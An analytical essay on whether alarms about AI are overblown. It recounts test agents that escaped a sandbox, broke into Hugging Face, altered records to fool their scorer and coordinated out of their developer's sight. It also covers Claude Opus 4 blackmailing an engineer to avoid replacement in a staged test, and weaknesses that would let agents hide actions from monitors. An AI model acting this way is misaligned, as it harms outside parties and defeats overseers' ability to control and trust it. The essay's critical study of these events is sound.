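People have also blamed AI agents for things they probably did not do. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, passed on an acquaintance's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible, though he said he was 98% certain that these were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the FAA's failure to a router installation, JPMorgan's to a software bug and Microsoft's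 to a shortage of network capacity.

### "A move toward taking over the lab"

In 2019 Pinker found it reassuring that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". Taken literally, his remark is now out of date, because in July AI agents took administrator control of a computer cluster belonging to the laboratory that was testing them.

But Pinker was answering people who feared a machine with a will to dominate, and these agents showed little sign of such a will. They were after a test score. They altered the records of their own work in about 7% of the transcripts, and the reasoning that investigators found for this was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. A machine determined to hold on to power would presumably have tried harder after Hugging Face shut the agents out, but one agent guessed that an overloaded service was to blame and decided to wait until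 it recovered.

The incident is better evidence for instrumental convergence, since many of the agents went after access that would be useful for almost any goal. Investigators had Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Sol classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as seeking credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly. Nobody checked these classifications carefully, so the exact numbers may be wrong. But OpenAI also found agents that had stopped looking for what would help with their own task and were gathering whatever access might be useful to the group.

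So systems with the dull and narrow goal of passing a test ended up seeking control over other people's computers, with no ambition for power in itself. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and ambition still holds, but it is less reassuring, because a break-in does harm whatever the motive.

Some agents still recognized limits. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. Some refused to take part in the attack at all. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in, often after noting that it was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

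### Was it just a badly run test?

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, gave the sceptical reading in an interview with Yascha Mounk. He considers AI wiping out humanity about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, and calls it a "made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films. He thinks they have also misunderstood the July attack. OpenAI turned off the model's safety controls on purpose, much as an engineer might cut a car's brake line to see what happens. The thousand agents were copies of one program that the company ran in parallel to save time. In his view, they did not break out of anything. The test environment failed, which he described as "incompetence and negligence".

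Much of this is right. The parallel copies were a normal way to run a test, and the damage was limited. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Kaplan also objects to language that gives programs intentions they don't have. The agents' notes about sacrifice and loyalty to the collective read like science fiction, but they don't prove that any agent felt loyal.

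But a security team has to predict what a program will do, whether or not the program has feelings. A thousand different people would probably have disagreed about breaking into another company, and a few might have called the police. The agents were copies of one model and shared its faults, which may be part of the reason so many joined. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

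A related defence is that the test asked for hacking. That explains why the agents were using those skills, but not why they used them on Hugging Face. The instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one target, and one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Agents had also misbehaved in tasks unrelated to security. One agent that was told to recreate a software package obtained the original through a flaw in the test and submitted a copy. In July OpenAI described another internally used model that often looked for ways to act outside its sandbox when it met an obstacle, where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI's example came from a contest in training small language models quickly.

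Kaplan's strongest charge is negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI also left its best monitors switched off. A developer that disables safeguards for a test should run it where a failure can't harm outsiders. But negligence only partly explains the attack, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and judged it sound, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

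Neither explanation supports the testing argument. If the cause was carelessness, a leading developer was careless with a powerful system, which Pinker in 2019 thought clever engineers would not be foolish enough to do. If the cause was an undiscovered flaw, careful engineers tested their precautions, which failed anyway.

Kaplan does not rely on the testing argument himself. He told Mounk that AI systems can do a lot of damage and that it matters very much whether companies have tested them properly. He compared them to a toy that a child might choke on. On that view, the remedy is ordinary product safety. California's lawsuit takes a similar approach, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000,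 which is trivial for OpenAI. California also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which would matter far more than penalties of that size.

### The pauses in training

After July, OpenAI halted runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and alignment. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company says these measures significantly set back its research, which is believable given how close its rivals were.

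OpenAI was training again by September. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and an agent contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for a second time. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

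Before resuming, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack the new defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and staff repaired the weaknesses they had used. The exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web depends on. OpenAI concluded that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while evading its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and the July agents were good at finding those.

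Pinker expects engineers to make this kind of adjustment, and some of the adjustments worked. After the crash in early July, the repairs worked for about a day before agents found new ways to communicate. After the August pause, the next reported escape came about a month later. Detection improved even more, taking eleven days in July but only a few minutes in September.

California alleges that the agents in the September run continued for another two hours after OpenAI's systems had detected the problem, until human reviewers stepped in. In August the company had written a rule that, for its most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If California is right, and if this alert was among the most severe, OpenAI broke its rule within a month of publishing it.

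Outside reviewers have also found weaknesses. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, reported several from a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

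OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for models in research, in internal use and on release. That comes close to accepting the case METR made in 2025. Defenders of the testing argument must now also show that a laboratory can contain a model well enough to find out whether it is dangerous. Staff can test a sandbox with the models they already have, as OpenAI did in September, but a new model may be better at escaping than any of them.

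### How far it was from a catastrophe

The incidents refute the fourth premise if it means that a system can't harm outsiders before release. Systems in training and under test broke into companies that had never agreed to take part. Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion, cancel credentials and repair its servers because of a model that had not been released.

The premise still stands if it means only that an unreleased system can't cause a catastrophe, because nothing close to one followed. Opening five datasets is far less serious than collapsing the internet, let alone causing human extinction. A system would need to be far more capable to do either, and it would probably need a reason to keep going after people began to fight back.

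It is harder to say how much of that distance was due to good engineering. The agents were looking for clues about a test, so they had little use for most of what they could reach. One of them held a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but decided against using it because of the ethical risk. An unrelated process shut down the attack's coordinators. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. None of these was a safeguard OpenAI had designed for the purpose, and the outside investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

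## How often have alarms about AI and other technologies been false?

OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirmed the July attack. Many earlier stories about dangerous AI had much weaker support, and people who call the danger fake news can point to real examples. But alarming reports can go wrong in different ways. Someone may invent the event, reporters may get a real event wrong, a forecast may fail, or readers may never hear about the conditions that produced a true finding.

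### Facebook's secret language

In June 2017, Facebook's AI researchers announced chatbots that bargained over books, hats and balls. Each bot knew what the items were worth to itself but not to the other, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The bots first learned by imitating 5,808 negotiations between people. One bot then practised against another, using reinforcement learning to win more points.

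*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) explains that when both bots learned at once, they drifted away from human language. This is not very surprising, since their points depended on the deal and not on the grammar. To prevent this, the researchers let only one bot learn and gave it a round of practice on human dialogue after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. Facebook described both precautions in its original announcement, a month before the scare began.

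Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traces how the story changed as news outlets repeated it. On 14 July the website Co.Design printed a garbled exchange between two bots and asked whether researchers should stop AI from inventing languages, but correctly reported that Facebook had decided to make the bots use plain English. Two weeks later the site Inquisitr reused the exchange in a story that recalled the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and Indian newspapers copied IANS. By then the reports described Facebook's decision as an emergency shutdown.

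British and Australian media ran similar stories. The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to an early correction, The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The BBC sent a reporter to check the claims, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Facebook had changed the experiment's settings because it wanted bots that could talk to people.

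The experiment was real, but the newspapers got the reason for the change wrong. They also overlooked a more interesting result. Some bots pretended to want a worthless item so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive". The deceit was harmless in a game about hats, but it is closer than the garbled English to what AI researchers worry about today.

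The fear of secret languages returned in February 2026 with Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents may post. Some agents seemed to be asking for channels where people couldn't watch them. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reported that a researcher had traced the most popular screenshots. Two led to people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Kahn thought that genuine posts of this kind probably imitated science fiction in the agents' training data. Batra added that the data no doubt also included news coverage of his own experiment.

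This is about as close to a hoax as AI stories get. But Moltbook did pose a more mundane danger, because the security firm Wiz found an unprotected database containing 1.5 million access keys and users' private messages. Five months later, OpenAI's agents did organise out of their developer's sight in the lead-up to attacking Hugging Face. Neither the fake screenshots nor their exposure was good evidence about whether agents would conspire.

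### The model that was "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. The next day the Independent ran a story headlined *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019).

OpenAI had been more cautious than that. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) does not use the phrase. It calls the decision an experiment and adds that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". EFF, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The complaint was fair, because outsiders could not get the model to test it.

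OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 step by step and the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. The public had only the smaller versions for most of the nine months before the full release, so the lack of misuse was weak evidence about the largest one, but no disaster followed the full release either.

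The alarm was wrong about GPT-2. OpenAI also predicted in its six-month review that the problems would grow with larger models. That prediction has held up better, since scammers and propagandists now use language models for the misuses OpenAI listed in 2019.

GPT-2 has since become the standard example of a false alarm. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and offered it to selected organisations so they could repair their software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* identifies one large difference: Anthropic had published evidence. Mythos produced 181 working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic later released the model to the public with guardrails, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, compared the episode with that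 of GPT-2 in 2019 and accused the company of playing the media "like a fiddle".

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested that suspicion against the public evidence. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known flaws into attacks (plausible range 3 to 13 months). The evidence that it was much better at finding flaws was mixed. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, software that many tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and reported four that were not real. The claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release is good advertising, as Marcus suspects, but much of it was also true.

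### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulated drone to a conference in London. The drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes refused it permission to fire. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator, who was stopping it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

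The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary of the talk. Around 1 June, news outlets reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in an Air Force simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run such a test. The Air Force also denied running one.

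"Fake news" is a reasonable description, because the simulation never took place, but there is no sign that anyone meant to deceive. Hamilton described a hypothetical case as if it had happened, and reporters trusted a senior officer who ought to have known.

Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He was partly right, because systems do exploit badly chosen scoring rules. In 2016, a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same targets for points without finishing the race. Only real tests could establish how often a military drone would exploit a bad scoring rule, and whether it would go as far as attacking its operator.

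### Claude's blackmail

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said its successor was more capable and shared its values.

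The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The article explained that the company in the test was fictional, but someone who read only the headline could easily picture a chatbot threatening its owner. Anthropic had deliberately left Claude little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Claude had more options, it preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

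The finding was true, but the headline left out the conditions. The 84% rate came from a scenario that testers had built to provoke bad behaviour, so it can't be used to predict how often Claude would blackmail an ordinary user. Anthropic knew of no case of Claude blackmailing anyone in real use.

The fact that the result came from a test is not enough reason to dismiss it, though some people do. In June 2025 Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers and found that models other than Claude behaved this way too. In one version, Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. What a model writes is an imperfect guide to what drives its behaviour, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude was only playing along with what it recognised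 as a test.

| Story | What the headlines claimed | What had happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook chatbots, 2017 | Facebook shut down bots that invented a language | Researchers made the bots keep to English | Misreported |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Its creators called it too dangerous to release | OpenAI withheld it for nine months and saw little misuse | Wrong forecast, with an exaggerated headline |
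| Air Force drone, 2023 | An AI drone killed its operator in a simulation | An officer described a thought experiment as a test | Invented, apparently by mistake |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | An AI blackmails people who try to remove it | The model did so in a test designed to provoke it | True finding without its context |

We can't use these stories to estimate how often AI alarms are false, because they are famous partly for having something wrong with them, and nobody has checked a representative sample. The word "fake" is also too broad for them, since only the drone story described an event that never happened.

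### The argument from failed prophecies

A broader argument draws on the history of technology. In 2019 Pinker wrote that events had "repeatedly refuted" the dark predictions of technological prophets, and offered the numbers 1984 and 2001 as reminders. The introduction to his essay lists past fears, including the population bomb, the Y2K bug and "grey goo". The list also includes Pandora and Frankenstein, which were not forecasts.

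*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay in Palladium magazine, finds almost no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation, even during the Industrial Revolution. Since then the public has feared new weapons, overpopulation, exhausted resources, global warming and now AI, and civilisation has survived. The essay concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It also concedes that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

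The list of past alarms is a sensible starting point, and someone who knows nothing else about a new prediction of disaster should expect it to fail. But the list doesn't refute the new prediction, because the earlier ones that failed did so for different reasons, and others haven't failed yet.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is the best example for the sceptics. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. They did not, and the world's population has since more than doubled. He can't claim his warning prevented the famine, because the plant breeding that raised harvests began long before he wrote the book.

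In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed all life on Earth. Nobody has built such machines, and Drexler later argued that useful nanotechnology would not need them. The fear faded because engineers took a different approach, so it was never tested.

Palladium's list also includes nuclear war and global warming, but neither case is settled. Eighty years without a nuclear war don't show that the danger was imaginary.

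### Did repairs prevent the Y2K disaster?

Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900. Newspapers warned that aircraft could crash and power grids could fail. Very little went wrong when the day came. By then, programmers had worked for years to find and correct the dates, governments and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and Russia and the United States had worked together to prevent false warnings of a missile attack.

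People who worked on the repairs say this outcome shows that they succeeded. Pinker disagreed in *Enlightenment Now*, pointing out that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems either. This is a good objection, because if the bug could have brought down civilisation, the places that ignored it should have suffered badly.

But places that did little often had fewer computers to go wrong, or used software that its makers had already corrected. Some faults that programmers missed also did harm. A computer at a Sheffield hospital miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Most likely, the bug was real and worth repairing, and the stories about the end of civilisation were nonsense.

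Pinker and the programmers are therefore partly arguing about different claims, and the same could happen with AI. If developers repair the faults that let agents escape, and nothing worse happens, some people will say the warnings were hysterical and others will say they worked. Settling the question requires looking at places that did not make the repairs, as Pinker did, but there may be no such places if the danger could spread across the whole internet.

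Scientists can sometimes settle whether an alarm is justified before a technology is used. In 2008, plaintiffs in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that smashes particles together, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth with even more energy for billions of years without destroying it, and experts overwhelmingly accepted this argument. Nobody has an equally strong argument about superintelligence, which has no natural precedent, and experts disagree about the danger.

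### Reassurances that failed

A list of false alarms leaves out false reassurances. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Less than twelve years after the speech, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

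Rutherford had evidence for his view, since splitting atoms in the experiments he knew used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to assume that nobody would find another way. Neither his error nor Ehrlich's settles whether today's sceptics are right, but Rutherford's makes it hard to treat an expert's confidence as conclusive.

In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that people had described as false alarms about health or the environment, and judged that only four really were. Most of the others involved real risks or questions that scientists had not settled. The agency favours precaution, and chemicals and food additives are not much like AI, so the proportion doesn't apply to AI. But the finding is a good reason to check whether each alarm on a list of false alarms was really false before counting it.

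### Prophecies that nobody could record

A further problem with using history to judge the risk of extinction is *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions from a sample that contains only survivors. If a prophecy of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record that it had. Every such prophecy on record must therefore have failed so far, however dangerous the world was.

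Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has introduced ten risky technologies. If each had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An outside observer of many planets should treat one planet's survival as evidence for the lower risk, by a factor of about 2.8. But a planet's inhabitants can only ever observe that they have survived. Some philosophers think the inhabitants can therefore learn nothing about the risk from their survival, while others would still count it as evidence. Either way, surviving ten technologies is at most weak evidence that the risk from each was 0.1% rather than 10%.

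History is a much better guide to smaller disasters than to human extinction, because smaller disasters leave witnesses. It also supports the sceptics indirectly. If technologies had often come close to ending humanity, several technological accidents should have killed a large share of the world's people, and none has. This is a good argument against any danger that would first appear in smaller forms, but a weaker one against the danger of an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to overpower humanity.

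### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Most of the well-known AI warnings were about later systems, not the model about to be released. The accusation that safety advocates were "crying wolf" would be damaging if they had predicted a catastrophe from each new model, since the models came out and no catastrophe followed.

In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that current AI tools "aren't very scary" but that scary ones might not be far away. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes him and accuses him of spreading panic to sell his products. That March the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but gave no date for any disaster. In Time magazine Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, predicted that everyone on Earth would die, but only if somebody built a superhuman AI under conditions like those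 of the time. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be called wrong until 2043.

People can ask for a precaution without predicting a disaster, just as they can fasten a seat belt without expecting a crash. But the critics have a point about urgency. People who demand an immediate stop suggest that the next model may be dangerous, and companies have since released many models more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe.

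Some advocates have raised alarms too early. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, proposed strict controls, including possible withdrawal, for a class of models that might pose an existential risk if badly misaligned. Its threshold was low enough to cover models the public could already download. An X account devoted to AI doom also announced that Claude had tried to steal its own weights, without mentioning that researchers had set up the experiment. One of the researchers objected that the post gave the wrong impression.

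Techdirt asks whether the "doomers" would ever admit that they were wrong. The question is awkward for Yudkowsky, who has repeatedly refused to say when he expects the disaster. Without a date, his forecast can never fail, but it can't earn him trust either. Others have risked giving dates. Coxon spoke of the end of this decade, and the story in *AI 2027* has humanity dying in 2030. If AI becomes far more capable and those years pass without anything close to a disaster, sceptics will have the failed predictions that they now mostly lack.

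### Questions to ask of an alarming report

The first question is whether the event happened in a test or in real use. Claude's blackmail happened in a staged scene with no real engineer. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and reached a real company, and in such a case it helps to ask who outside the laboratory was affected.

It also matters what people had told the system to do. An agent that breaks into a computer at its user's request shows skill, but if it had been told to stay inside one target, the break-in also shows a fault in its behaviour. Nobody could say how much owners had prompted the agents that posted on Moltbook, so the posts were hardly evidence of anything.

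The credibility of an alarm also depends on who reports it and how they know. A company that admits its own AI agents broke into a competitor's servers is a better source than an anonymous screenshot, and two organisations that investigated separately are better still. Five newspapers that all copied the same news agency may be no better than one.

Finally, readers can look for the original document, which is often free and sometimes short, and find the part that describes how the researchers set up the test. Facebook's announcement and Anthropic's system card both contained the facts that the headlines left out. If there is no document, it is usually worth waiting before sharing the story. The correction to the drone story came about a day after the headlines.

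## Do motives explain the warnings, or the dismissals?

Admitting to break-ins hurts AI companies. Their staff's warnings that the next model could endanger everyone are harder to judge, because the companies sell the models. Much of the alarm in September 2026 came from people who were building AI or had just stopped, so critics on the left and the right asked what those people stood to gain.

Critics have suggested that frightening talk about AI advertises a powerful product, brings in rules that keep rivals out, or draws attention away from the harm AI already does. The last two charges are hard to combine. Rules can keep rivals out only if the talk leads to legislation, but people who complain of distraction usually mean that the talk helps companies avoid legislation. A company could want strict licences for new models and no rules about biased ones, but a critic who believes this needs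 separate evidence for each aim.

### Fear as advertising

A warning that a product might destroy the world also implies that it is very powerful, which may attract customers and investors. The science writer Philip Ball makes a subtle version of this argument in Prospect. He says that AI companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations the rest of us can't understand, and that enthusiasts and doomsayers both help the companies by proclaiming how awesome the technology is. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that journalists treat people inside the industry as the experts and pay little attention to its critics.

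Ball thinks the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves, and he does not accuse them of lying. Another sceptic, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, found the evidence for approaching superintelligence flimsy but rejected the idea that the worry is a grift. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) wrote that the AI risk community "is not full of cynics and frauds". If Ball and Salvaggio are right, the warnings may be mistaken but are not a hoax, because a hoax requires someone who knows the claims are false.

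Many of the people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives. This answers the charge of salesmanship well, but Ball's argument less well, since a professor who doesn't profit from the industry can still share its assumptions.

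Alex Kantrowitz, a technology journalist, thinks the advertising theory gets the incentives backwards. He notes in Big Technology that politicians responded to the warnings from Anthropic's researchers by calling for hearings and pauses, while the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," he wrote. Some of the industry's supporters agree. After the November elections, an opinion piece in Dossier by a self-described "unapologetically pro-AI" writer accused Dario Amodei of hurting his own side with apocalyptic talk. It cited a July Gallup survey in which only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

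The warnings could have been an advertising campaign even if the campaign failed, and the general public is not the only audience. A bank choosing security software might be impressed by a model that frightens the bank's customers. But advertising explains some warnings better than others. It costs a company nothing to hint that its product is very powerful. A request for binding limits is harder to explain as advertising, because the company would lose sales if anyone granted it.

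The people who speak out can gain too. Kantrowitz mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though he adds that these rewards don't invalidate what they say. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned, and nobody can yet tell whether his fame will make up for the loss. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". To support that claim, Sacks would need evidence that someone arranged it, such as a message or a payment, and not just a list of people who benefited.

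### Rules that shut out rivals

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Large companies can profit even from strict rules, because they can spread the cost over more sales. If a compulsory safety review cost $10 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $5 million in the bank could not afford it.

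Sacks has made this charge against Anthropic for more than a year. Freedom Bunker's admiring article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his statements. In May 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar, he said that Anthropic sought headlines with "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern". That October he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened start-ups. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal he attributed to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China pulled ahead.

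When Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to go ahead. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduced his post of 13 September, in which he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most advanced AI, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. He added that if they demanded their preferred regulations first, people would know the call was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

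The challenge is fair because it asks the companies to give something up themselves. OpenAI has partly met it by pausing training twice and cancelling a release. But a company could also refuse to slow down alone because it sincerely expects a less careful rival to overtake it. Sacks replies that nobody else is close to the two companies, but they are close to each other. Each would therefore want the other to promise to slow down too, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to hold back. In the same post, Sacks told them to agree not to build superintelligence and to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption.

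His own account of their motives also makes it hard to call the danger a hoax. He wrote that slowing down is good business, because the companies face enormous liability if their products enable a seriously damaging cyberattack, and because customers dislike models that act without authorisation. That may well be why they want to slow down, but a company has no reason to fear such lawsuits unless its models might cause that kind of damage.

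The charge of regulatory capture is easier to check than most claims about motives, because anyone can read a proposal and see which companies it would burden. Anthropic's framework exempts start-ups through revenue and spending thresholds, which a company trying to crush them would be unlikely to propose. The suspicion still has some basis, because the rules could burden mid-sized rivals and Congress could later lower the thresholds.

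Proof that AI companies were attempting regulatory capture would not settle whether the danger is real. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFC refrigerant gases, publicly backed international limits on them. Critics suspected that it hoped to profit from selling substitutes, but whatever its motive, CFCs were damaging the ozone layer.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Bender and Alex Hanna, who researches how AI worsens inequality, wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American. They argued that AI companies use talk of extinction to distract regulators with imaginary scenarios. The real harms they listed were wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages.

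Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, compares AI companies with the tobacco industry in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, a tactic many industries copied. According to Kayser-Bril, AI companies use a new tactic of drawing attention to terrible future risks, which makes present ones look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they make. His evidence is mostly about timing. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction and, seconds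 later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023, and politicians may have changed their minds because of what they saw it do. He thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it than followed a secret plan.

One part of the charge can be tested on individuals, namely whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten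 the real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

| Study (2024) | Participants | Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | AI seemed more capable of causing them (+0.18 on a 5-point scale) |
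| May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Their impact seemed smaller (−0.42 on a 10-point scale) |
| June | 4,800 in the US | No clear change in capability, likelihood or impact |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. Only the May result looks like distraction. It fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger June study.

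These experiments measured ratings shortly after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show what months of coverage would do. Participants can also give every harm a high rating, whereas parliaments and foundations have to divide limited time and money among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether institutions shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

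Swoboda and colleagues looked at how talk of extinction affects institutions. Critics say it increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, and draws the attention of companies and politicians to the future. The philosophers asked whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction had distracted lawmakers.

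A few American examples can't show what happened in Brussels, and the philosophers concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone who worries about bias might spend a research budget on cleaning training data, which would do little against a system that escapes its developer's control.

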